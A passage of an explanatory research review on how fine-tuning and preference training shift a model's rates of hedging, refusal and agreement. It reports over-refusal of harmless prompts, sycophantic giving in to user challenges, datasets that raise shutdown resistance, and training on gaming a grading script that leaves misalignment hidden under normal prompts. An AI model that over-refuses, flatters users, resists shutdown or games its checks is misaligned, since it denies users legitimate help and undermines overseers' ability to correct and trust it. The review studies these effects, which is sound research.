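SFT on the chosen responses would train the model to hedge 70 percent of the time in all three cases. Preference fine-tuning would produce a model that nearly always hedges, one that hasn't changed, or one that almost never hedges, depending on the case.

The two kinds of 70 percent are equivalent for a reward model when every pair is mixed, with one response that hedges and one that doesn't, as in the top row. If both responses come from a model that hedges with probability h, and the hedging response wins a mixed pair with probability p, the share of chosen responses that hedge is h² + 2h(1 − h)p. When h is 0.5, a 70 percent win rate means that 60 percent of chosen responses hedge, and reaching 70 percent would take a 90 percent win rate.

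A type of answer can win most mixed pairs and still have a lower average reward. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap in average reward is the average log odds of winning, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose a hedged answer beats each of nine unhedged rivals 60 percent of the time, but beats a tenth, exceptionally good one only 1 percent of the time. It wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, yet its reward is slightly below the rivals' average. Strong optimization would then favor the exceptional unhedged answer.

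The formula also applies to each prompt separately. If hedged answers always win on medical questions and always lose on the others, much as in dataset B earlier, training to the optimum leaves the pooled rate of hedging at about the share of questions that are medical.

### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

The textbook explanation for the loss of variety is instead that SFT and reinforcement learning minimize different KL divergences. The value of a KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. As Lambert explains, SFT minimizes the forward divergence, KL(target‖model), and reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimizes the reverse one, KL(model‖target). The forward divergence becomes very large when the model rarely does something that the target does often, so it has a reputation for covering all the target's modes (its peaks of probability). The reverse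 divergence mainly penalizes the model for doing things that the target rarely does, and penalizes omissions less, so it has a reputation for seeking out one mode.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this explanation misidentifies the cause. The textbook picture comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve for a target with two peaks. Minimizing the forward divergence stretches the curve across both peaks, while minimizing the reverse divergence places it over one. A flexible model can fit both peaks, and both divergences reach zero when it matches the target.

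For a target of 70 percent, both divergences are lowest at q = 0.7, so the direction of the divergence alone can't turn 70 percent into 99.98 percent.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training target itself. They show that maximizing reward with the usual KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence to the distribution proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). In the example with β = 0.1, that distribution puts 99.98 percent of its probability on hedged responses, so a model that collapses has learned its target correctly. For two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, a reward difference of only 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is.

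They also consider replacing the penalty with a forward one, KL(reference‖model), which some developers use in the hope of preserving variety. The optimal probability of a response is then β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a 70 percent win rate and an even reference model, this gives:

| Penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
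| Reverse KL (usual) | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| Forward KL | 68.3% | 78.6% | 94.4% | 99.4% |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under the forward penalty, the total probability of all responses except the top one is at most β times their total probability under the reference model, divided by the smallest reward gap. Here that limit is 5.9 percent at β = 0.1, close to the actual 5.6 percent. The minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β with the forward penalty, but exponentially as 1/β grows with the usual penalty. Neither penalty preserves a 70/30 split when β is small.

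Other researchers still attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds, and proposes using an approximation to the forward divergence instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also argues for alternatives to reverse KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to GX-Chen and colleagues' view. It traces the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty opposes.

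One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the target doesn't fully explain the loss of variety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the two answers should keep their original ratio. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most of those runs it was 1, which the original model already favored. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain those runs, but not any run that settled on 2, because the target favors 1 at every β. Chance events early in training, amplified as the model learns from its own samples, seem a more likely cause. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes a similar process, so both accounts are probably partly right. The formula gives the optimum that training moves toward, but actual runs can lose variety in other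 ways too.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far the raters have had an opinion about hedging. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference fine-tuning can sharpen a model even where raters have no opinion on the substance, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it as an extra term in the reward:

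r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + noise

Here r_true is the response's actual usefulness, and α measures how strongly raters favor text that a base model finds likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training only raises the reference model's probabilities to the power γ.

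To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and helpfulness separately. They tested whether the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

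With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If a reference model gave only two answers, a hedged one 70 percent of the time and an unhedged one 30 percent of the time, and raters found them equally useful, the trained model would hedge 99.7 percent of the time. But γ applies to individual responses. If the 70 percent is divided equally among seven hedged wordings, as in the earlier example, each is less likely than the single unhedged answer, and the hedging rate falls to 0.4 percent. Typicality bias could therefore nearly eliminate a behavior that the reference model showed most of the time.

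These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from average log-likelihoods per token and from helpfulness ratings, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and a Bradley–Terry reward. The evidence that the bias exists is much stronger than the evidence for any particular γ. Their remedy is verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks the model for several responses along with their probabilities. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response directly.

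### How close do real runs come to the optimum?

When developers stop training long before the optimum, the model can keep a good deal of variety, but it would match the raters' frequency only by coincidence. Suppose raters prefer hedging 70 percent of the time, the reference model hedges half the time, and β = 0.1. The log odds of hedging then have to move from 0 to 8.47 to reach the optimum. A model trained half that distance hedges 98.6 percent of the time, and one trained a quarter of it hedges 89 percent of the time. A model trained a tenth of the distance hedges 70 percent of the time, which would look like perfect matching. Xiao and colleagues likewise argue that stopping early reduces the bias but leaves the target biased.

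Their experiments give some idea of how far a model moves. They trained Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, with standard RLHF at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and reported a KL divergence from the reference model of just 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.01 at the other two settings. These look like averages per token, since the reported entropy would be implausibly low for whole responses. Over responses of 108 to 131 tokens, they would add up to between 1 and 7. That is still small for a whole response, but going from hedging half the time to hedging always requires a divergence of only 0.69. One behavior can therefore change completely even when the overall divergence is small.

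DPO raises a different issue, because it derives a predicted win rate from the language model itself:

predicted win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

where z is how far training has moved the log odds of the preferred response relative to the other one. DPO's loss is the logarithmic loss on this prediction. If 70 percent of raters prefer the hedged answer, the loss is lowest when the predicted win rate is 70 percent. In this sense DPO does match the frequency in its data, for the same reason that SFT does. But at β = 0.1, the log odds have to move by 8.47 for the model to predict a 70 percent win rate, and users see the responses, not the prediction.

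This assumes that the data show the raters' true preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that a true preference of 80 percent can easily look unanimous with only a few ratings. Three raters would all choose the preferred answer 51 percent of the time. The reward gap that fits a unanimous preference is infinite, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero, regardless of β.

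They demonstrated this in a toy problem with three actions and one comparison for each pair. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO converged to always taking the action that won both its comparisons. Language models share what they learn across prompts, so conflicting judgments on similar questions can partly cancel out. Still, a model that can memorize individual comparisons may move closer to certainty than the formula predicts.

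Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the win rate p instead of its log odds. With two responses, evenly sampled pairs and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the trained model's log odds are (p − 0.5)/β. At β = 1, a model trained on a unanimous preference then produces the preferred response 62 percent of the time instead of 100. But IPO still sharpens when β is small. At β = 0.1, a 70 percent preference becomes 88 percent, and a unanimous one becomes 99.3 percent.

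Imperfect reward models may make RLHF less extreme than DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit the raters' choices, which avoids infinite reward gaps and keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. But at β = 0.1, for the trained model to hedge 70 percent of the time, matching the raters' 70 percent preference for hedging, the reward model would have to estimate that preference at only about 52 percent. If it estimated 60 percent, the trained model would still hedge 98.3 percent of the time.

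Reward models can also favor the wrong behavior. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples increased the rate of agreement on prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports the claim that optimization amplifies whichever behavior the reward favors on a given prompt, though that behavior may not be the one most raters would have chosen.

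### Measured rates before and after DPO

A direct test of the formula would fix a known win rate, run DPO at several values of β, and measure how often the behavior appeared before and after training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the before-and-after frequency of a behavior that was almost absent from the preference comparisons.

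The researchers took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and challenged each answer with one of 11 prompts, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The behavior rate, which is how often the model switched to a wrong answer, was 12 percent for Olmo 3 7B after SFT and 32 percent after DPO.

In half of the main DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge. A model trained on this half alone gave in 35 percent of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced that to 0.6 percent. Only 4 percent of the conversations in the full dataset had more than one turn, and the researchers found no examples of a model wrongly giving in. The behavior was therefore practically absent from the chosen responses, but its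 rate in the trained model still rose or fell depending on which model's responses were labeled as chosen.

Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the paired models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other preference methods raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, including IPO, despite its bounded gap.

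These results fit the idea that preference fine-tuning learns from differences between responses, but the increase was far smaller than the optimum would suggest. If the trained model had fully learned the contrast between the two Qwen models, its odds of giving in should have risen by a factor of at least 22.5 at any β of 1 or less. Its rate of giving in rose from 12 to 35 percent, which is an increase in the odds by a factor of about 4. The comparisons rarely involved giving in directly, so this is a hard case for the formula, and the shift should be larger for something like hedging that raters can see in every response. Slocum and colleagues found the predicted overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, where a DPO-trained model was noticeably less well calibrated than the SFT model it started from. They attribute this to the KL penalty, and their proposed fix, soft preference learning,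 controls variety separately from closeness to the reference model.

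## The case that the ratio alone does not set the rate

The third position is that a model also learns which prompts call for a behavior, so its rate of that behavior depends on the cues in the training data and on the prompts it later receives. On this view, the data rate is often the wrong starting point for predicting the model's rate, though both matching and sharpening start there.

Dataset B, where only the medical questions get a hedge, is the simplest case. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly will hedge 10 percent of the time if 10 percent of its users' questions are medical, and all of the time in a product for hospital patients where every question is medical. The hedging rate can therefore rise from 70 percent in the training data to 100 percent in use without any sharpening.

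In general, if a share m of users' questions are medical, and the model hedges at rate h₁ on those and h₀ on the others, then

pooled rate = m·h₁ + (1 − m)·h₀

Suppose that in the training data, 90 percent of answers to medical questions are hedged, as are 23.3 percent of answers to other questions. If 70 percent of the questions are medical, the overall hedging rate is again 70 percent. A model that matches the rate for each type of question will hedge 30 percent of the time if a tenth of its users' questions are medical, and 90 percent of the time if they all are.

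### How a cue changes the rate

This assumes that the model can distinguish medical questions from others. It has to infer from examples what the hedged or refused prompts have in common, and it may learn a cruder rule than the developer intended.

A hypothetical training set has 10,000 examples, of which 500 are refusals of harmful requests. The word "kill" appears in 300 of the refused requests and in 50 of the 9,500 answered ones. A model that used only this word to decide whether to refuse, and matched the refusal rates in the data, would refuse 86 percent of requests containing it (300 of 350) and about 2 percent of all others.

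If 450 of the ordinary answered requests were replaced with harmless ones that contain the word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the data rate would still be 5 percent. But a model relying on the word would now refuse 300 of the 800 requests containing it, or 37.5 percent. A model that could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would refuse all 500 harmful ones and none of the others. Cross-entropy favors matching the data's frequencies within whatever groups of prompts the model can distinguish, so the same data rate can lead to any of these results.

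### Refusing most harmful prompts after a few percent of refusals

Refusals are a good test case because developers normally pair them with one kind of prompt. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) found that a small set of safety examples made open models much safer, but too many made them overly cautious. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding as safe responses to about 95 percent of harmful prompts when safety examples made up about 5 percent of the data.

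Every harmful prompt in the training data was paired with a refusal, and the model refused about 95 percent of harmful prompts, so it came close to matching the data. Comparing that 95 percent with the refusal rate in the pooled data gives a strange result, because odds of 1 to 19 become 19 to 1 and the sharpening exponent k would be −1.

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on three newer models, using 1,000 refusals and 20,000 general examples, so refusals made up 4.8 percent of the data. Two of the models then refused more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, and the smallest refused more than 75 percent. They also refused over 20 percent of harmless prompts that looked harmful, a problem known as over-refusal. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10 percent probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

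Their explanation is that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. They estimated this similarity from the model's gradients, the directions in which training on each prompt would push its weights. Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes had high similarity throughout training, so refusals learned on one group spread to the other.

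López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, saw far more spillover when they trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of manipulative political requests. Its refusal rate on new requests of that kind rose from 9 to 85 percent. The rate also rose from 2 to 74 percent on the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which resemble harmful ones but mostly have nothing to do with politics.

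### The wording of a refusal

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied both the share of safety examples and the form of the responses. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples plus 256 to 2,048 harmful requests. Each request had three versions of its response: a bare refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), an explanation of why the request was harmful, and the refusal followed by the explanation. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that the trained models refused.

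| Safety share of the data | Llama 3.1 8B, bare refusal | Llama, refusal and reason | Llama, reason only | Gemma 2 9B, refusal and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 52% | 61% | 29% | 56% |
| 33% | 68% | 63% | 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 76% | 64% | 29% | 57% |
| 67% | 84% | 65% | 30% | 58% |

Llama's over-refusal rose steadily with the safety share when the examples were bare refusals, but hardly changed with reasons only, even as the share more than tripled. Gemma's over-refusal rose and then fell back. The dataset also grew as the researchers added safety examples, so the table doesn't separate the effect of a larger share from the effect of more examples.

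A cleaner comparison keeps the safety requests and their share of the training data fixed and changes only the responses. With 256 safety examples, moving the refusal sentence from the beginning of the response to the end reduced Llama's over-refusal from 61 to 40 percent. Dropping the sentence and naming the specific harmful act in the explanation reduced it to 20 percent. On each of two sets of plainly harmful requests, every version of the model complied with at most 6 percent.

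Kim and Kim think the model learns to tie a stock refusal to superficial features of the prompt, while an explanation forces it to use the prompt's meaning. Over-refusal stayed about as low when the explanations were cut to one sentence, so their length doesn't account for the difference.

### Adding answers to look-alike prompts

If refusals spread through shared cues, training on answered prompts with the same cues should limit the spread. López-Ávila and colleagues turned their harmful political requests into pairs, with a harmful and a harmless version on the same topic. Adding such pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless requests in new pairs from 33 to 4 percent, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 92 to 88 percent. The researchers caution that the datasets they compared also differed in other ways.

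The source of the answers also mattered. In a separate comparison using the same source of prompts, XSTest refusals fell from 15 to 5 percent when answers written by another model were replaced with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of cues more directly. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. After training on refusals plus general instructions, a version of Llama 3 without its original safety training refused 71 percent of these cleaned-up requests. The model refused less often as the researchers reworded the requests further from the originals, down to 45 percent.

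They then compared two sets of answered prompts to train on alongside the refusals. One was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The other was 248 examples built from the cleaned-up requests.

| Test prompts | Refused, with 22,000 general examples | Refused, with 248 matched examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school math | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 99.1% | 5.4% |
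| General chat | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard look-alikes | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The model answered harmful prompts slightly more often with the matched set, at 8 percent on the largest benchmark compared with 1 percent. The training loss weighted the refused and answered parts separately, so the counts don't give the effective data rates. Still, the set with nearly 90 times as many answered examples produced far more refusals, when it should have produced fewer if only the number of answered examples mattered.

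The training method affected how far the refusals spread. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the model refused no math problems after training on either set. The two sets still differed on the hard look-alikes, at 98 percent versus 57 percent.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) added 1,300 harmless prompts that look harmful, each paired with an answer, to 12,000 general examples, so that they made up about 10 percent of the training data. Llama 3 8B's share of useful responses to new prompts of this kind rose from 57 to 99 percent, and the model still responded safely to at least 95 percent of harmful prompts on each of four benchmarks.

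The result for models trained on step-by-step reasoning was more surprising. Adding look-alikes raised the share of safe responses on one harmful-prompt benchmark from 17 to 100 percent, even though the added responses avoided outright refusals. Those responses did distinguish safe readings of a request from unsafe ones, and the model evidently applied that distinction to requests with no safe reading.

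### Which refusals, and how many

The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks tends to erode a model's safety training. To prevent this, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, added 1 percent safety examples when fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on seven such tasks. Attacks succeeded 59 percent of the time on average with randomly chosen examples, and 14 percent of the time with examples chosen because the model's own response was furthest from the safe one.

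In a simpler test, the researchers gave every harmful request the same one-sentence refusal and varied only the requests. Training on requests the model had been answering worked better than training on requests it already refused.

More safety data can make a model less safe. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned models on a fixed number of examples and varied the share of safety data from 0 to 30 percent. In most cases, the rate of harmful responses was lowest at a share of about 10 percent and then increased. For Llama 3 fine-tuned on math problems, the rate on one benchmark rose from 0.9 to 8.1 percent as the share approached 30 percent.

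Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data makes the model worse at distinguishing what is unsafe. Alternatively, the useful examples may have run out. The researchers aimed for half of the safety data to be requests the model had originally answered unsafely, but these made up less than 10 percent of the available pool. A larger share of safety data may therefore have contained proportionally more requests the model already refused, which were less useful in *DataRx*.

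### Refusals without any prompts

A model can sometimes refuse the right prompts even when its training data doesn't show which prompts call for a refusal. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned base models on responses without their prompts. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, so refusals made up 9, 17 or 33 percent of the data.

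The training data contained no prompts, so nothing in the examples linked refusals to harmful requests. The trained models still mostly refused unsafe requests, at rates approaching those of models trained with the prompts included, and they wrongly refused safe requests about as often as those models did. Had they simply reproduced the refusal rate in the data, they might have refused up to a third of all requests, safe or unsafe. The refusals explained which safety rule applied, so the models could draw on what they had learned in pretraining about which requests fit such explanations.

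The same mixture of responses led to very different rates on safe and unsafe prompts, which is strong evidence for the third position. It also means that a developer can only partly control where a behavior appears by changing the training prompts.

### Hedging, abstention and agreement

Some of these results concern hedging. Kim and Kim's judge counted an answer to a safe prompt as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer, so their over-refusal rates include hedged answers. The training responses in *FalseReject* are also a kind of hedge, since they answer the safe reading of a question, warn about the unsafe one and end with a caution. Accuracy on math and general knowledge changed little after training on them, but that doesn't show whether the model began adding warnings to ordinary answers.

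The order of training can affect abstention, where a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models in two stages, one to decline questions they couldn't answer and one to decline harmful requests. When safety training came first, the models gave substantially fewer correct answers to knowledge questions. The reverse order preserved correct answers and still produced both kinds of refusal.

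Agreement with the user can change even when the data contain almost no examples of it, as Blank and colleagues found with DPO.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, show that supervised fine-tuning can have similarly unexpected effects. Their automated search found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that make a model show some behavior, such as resisting shutdown, more often. In 63 percent of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample could tell which behavior a dataset would induce. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and a frontier language model was right 86 percent of the time. The search kept only datasets that had such effects, so it doesn't show how common the effects are in normal training data.

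### Archaic bird names

In an experiment with bird names, the data share and the behavior rate moved in opposite directions. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, on requests to name a bird. Each request came from a user called Michael, and the answers were obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). They then asked the models ten general questions unrelated to birds, and a language model judged whether each response had a 19th-century persona.

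Models trained only on 600 examples with archaic bird names showed the persona in at most 10 percent of responses to Michael. Adding 20,000 contrasting examples, in which users called James or Alice made the same requests and got still-current bird names from the same book, raised the rate on prompts from Michael to 72 percent for Qwen and 77 percent for Gemma. The rate stayed low for other names. The added examples reduced the archaic share of the data from 100 percent to 2.9 percent.

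The number of archaic examples still mattered. Gemma's rate was 7.7 percent in a dataset of the same total size with only 100 of them. But the archaic share alone could not predict the rate. With the total fixed at 5,000 examples, the rate peaked at intermediate shares and was at most 4.9 percent when the data were all archaic or all modern.

Their other main experiment helps rule out longer training as the cause. A model instructed to speak German wrote Michael lists of numbers containing no German. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when it trained for as many steps as the largest mixture required. When the training data also included 100,000 lists from the uninstructed model, the copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 59 percent when 30 percent of the lists came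 from the instructed model and 0 percent when all or none of them did, a pattern that no sharpening exponent can describe.

### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has two inputs, the task (naming birds or continuing number lists) and the name Michael. In the original examples, the two always occur together, so either could explain the unusual behavior. Contrasting examples have the same task without the name or the behavior, so the name becomes the better explanation.

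Let u be the weight the regression gives to the task and v the weight it gives to the name. With n_p examples that have the name and n_c contrasting ones, the regression in effect minimizes

n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q·n_c)u² + c·v²

The first term is small when the task and the name together account for the behavior. The others penalize putting weight on either one, where a and c reflect the model's tendency to stay close to how it started. The quantity q measures how closely the contrasting task resembles the original, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. General questions contain the name but not the task, so the behavior carries over to them only through v. Solving for v gives

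v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a task changes far more of the text than a name does, and a small weight on the task is enough to fit the data. So without contrast, nearly all the weight goes to the task. The table uses their illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 original examples.

| Contrasting examples | v if q = 1 | v if q = 0.1 | v if q = 0 |
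| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 37% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 3% |

In line with the right-hand column, the persona almost never appeared when general instructions replaced the modern bird names. Modern names for the same species as the archaic ones worked best, and names of other species worked less well.

The account fails when there are very many original examples. With these constants, v cannot exceed about 3 percent without contrast, yet Gemma answered in German 74 percent of the time in one run trained only on 100,000 of the original lists. The choice of optimizer, which the regression leaves out, also changed the results. The researchers present the account as a simplified hypothesis, and it seems most useful for predicting which kinds of added data will have an effect.

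The same mechanism can complicate inoculation prompting, the technique used in Tan and colleagues' Spanish and French experiment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading script, each with an instruction to do so. Under that instruction, 6.7 percent of the model's responses to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3 percent before training. When four fifths of the examples were instead normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the gaming instruction rose to 15.7 percent. The rate under the normal instruction was 4.5 percent, so a developer who tested only normal prompts would have missed the change.

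### Does this count against matching?

These results show that a behavior's pooled rate in the training data is not enough to predict how often a deployed model will show that behavior. They provide much less evidence about whether a model matches the data on any given prompt.

In most of the refusal studies, as in dataset B, all the training examples for each kind of prompt show the same behavior, so even a perfect measurement couldn't distinguish matching from sharpening. Over-refusal occurs on prompts that differ from those in the data, where low training loss doesn't guarantee any particular behavior.

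The measurements have a similar limitation. Kim and Kim, Lu and colleagues, and An and colleagues all had their models choose the most likely token at every step, so each prompt always gets the same response. An over-refusal rate of 52 percent then means that the model refused 52 percent of the prompts, but its probability of refusing each of those prompts could be only slightly above one half.

A direct test would use prompts for which a hedged and an unhedged answer are both acceptable. Researchers would assign hedges at random to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the examples, keep the prompts and dataset size fixed, and sample many responses to each of a set of similar new prompts. Random assignment is essential because if longer questions got more hedges, the model could learn to hedge on long questions.

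None of the refusal studies does this, and only a few of the other experiments come close. Skobelev and colleagues used survey proportions unchanged, Barzdukas and colleagues marked each character with a fixed phrase, and Nakkiran and Bansal used image classifiers. All three found rates fairly close to those in the data, so the evidence that cues matter is compatible with models roughly matching the data when the prompts are held fixed.

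## A coin-flip experiment in which supervised fine-tuning overshot

In one experiment, models missed the frequencies in their training data by a wide margin, even though the researchers kept the prompts fixed and used only supervised fine-tuning. The experiment comes from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a language model can work out a fact that no single training example states. In one of the paper's five tasks, the fact was how often an imaginary coin lands heads, and each training example gave the result of one flip.

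The task had four coins, called KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. In every training run, two coins were fair, one favored heads and one favored tails. The favored side came up 70 percent of the time in half of the runs and 80 percent in the other half. The biases moved between coins from run to run, so a chance association with a coin's name couldn't affect the overall result. The prompts were short Python programs in 15 forms. One printed the flip, so the answer was "H" or "T", and another printed whether the coin had landed tails, so the answer was "Yes" or "No".

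Fifteen forms, four coins and two outcomes make 120 distinct examples. The researchers repeated these to fill 6,000 rows, with 100 rows for each combination of form and coin. For an 80 percent coin, 80 of those rows had the common answer and 20 had the rare one. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and eight of GPT-4, all 2023 versions. Training used batches of four and made four passes (epochs) over the data, so each prompt came up 400 times.

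The researchers expected the models to converge on the true frequencies. Instead they got this:

| Share of the answer in the data | Average probability in the trained models | Sharpening exponent k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 50% | undefined |
| 70% | 82% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 97% | 2.5 |

The table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. The 20 percent and 80 percent rows show the same error twice, because they cover the two sides of the same coins. The 50 percent row shows almost nothing, because it averages both sides of each fair coin, and that average is one half whatever the model has learned. But the overshoot was consistent, with every model trained on 80 percent coins giving the common answer a probability above 90 percent.

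The models still treated 70 and 80 percent coins differently. Asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, all of them favored 0.8, but the ones trained on 0.8 favored it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues used that difference to identify which coin each model had been trained on, and were right for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. But GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at reproducing the frequencies.

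### Why memorization doesn't explain it

Memorizing the whole dataset would not explain the overshoot, even though the model saw each of the 120 distinct examples an average of 200 times. One answer followed the prompts 80 times in 100, and the other followed the same prompts the rest of the time, so a model that had memorized the dataset would give the first answer a probability of 80 percent.

The loss on the training data supports the same conclusion. For an 80 percent coin, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.500. A model that assigns the common answer a probability of 97 percent has a loss of 0.726, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by treating the coin as fair. These models therefore did worse on their training data than random guessing would, whereas overfitting normally means doing too well on it.

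The size of individual training steps shows how odd this is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out how cross-entropy changes a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens. A step raises the score of the token in the example in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If the common answer has probability q, each common example pushes it up by 1 − q and each rare example pushes it down by q. For an 80 percent coin, the pushes balance when

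0.8(1 − q) = 0.2q

which gives q = 0.8. At 97 percent, the upward pushes average 0.024 and the downward ones 0.194, so ordinary training should have brought the probability back down quickly.

Random noise doesn't account for the overshoot either. Small batches make q fluctuate during training, but in this simple setting it still averages 80 percent. The finite-sample error that Skobelev and colleagues describe can also explain little of the overshoot, because the data contained nearly the exact ratio for every prompt.

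### The researchers' two guesses

Treutlein and colleagues say they don't know the cause but suggest two possibilities. The first is RLHF, which OpenAI had already used to train both models. RLHF can cause mode collapse, and perhaps the same mechanism made the learned biases too strong.

There is decent evidence that chat models start out overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that various open models became significantly worse calibrated after instruction tuning. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 14 language models concentrated their probability on a few of the valid answers. When they asked a chat version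 of Olmo 3 for three random digits, a handful of sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. They leave open which stage of training causes this.

A fixed preference in the starting model could explain the overshoot only if it favored the right answer for every coin. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that all the models it tested leaned toward heads before seeing any flips, which might help explain an overshoot toward heads but not an equal one toward tails. To explain both, the starting model would have to affect how strongly training moves the answer in whichever direction the data point. But SFT can undo inherited collapse, at least with plenty of varied data. The models that Skobelev and colleagues brought close to the human level of variety were also chat models, and three of them were heavily collapsed at the start.

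The second guess is that OpenAI's service does something undisclosed that usually helps but has the side effect of making the model overshoot on coin flips. The researchers set a learning-rate multiplier of 1 but had no access to the underlying training algorithm.

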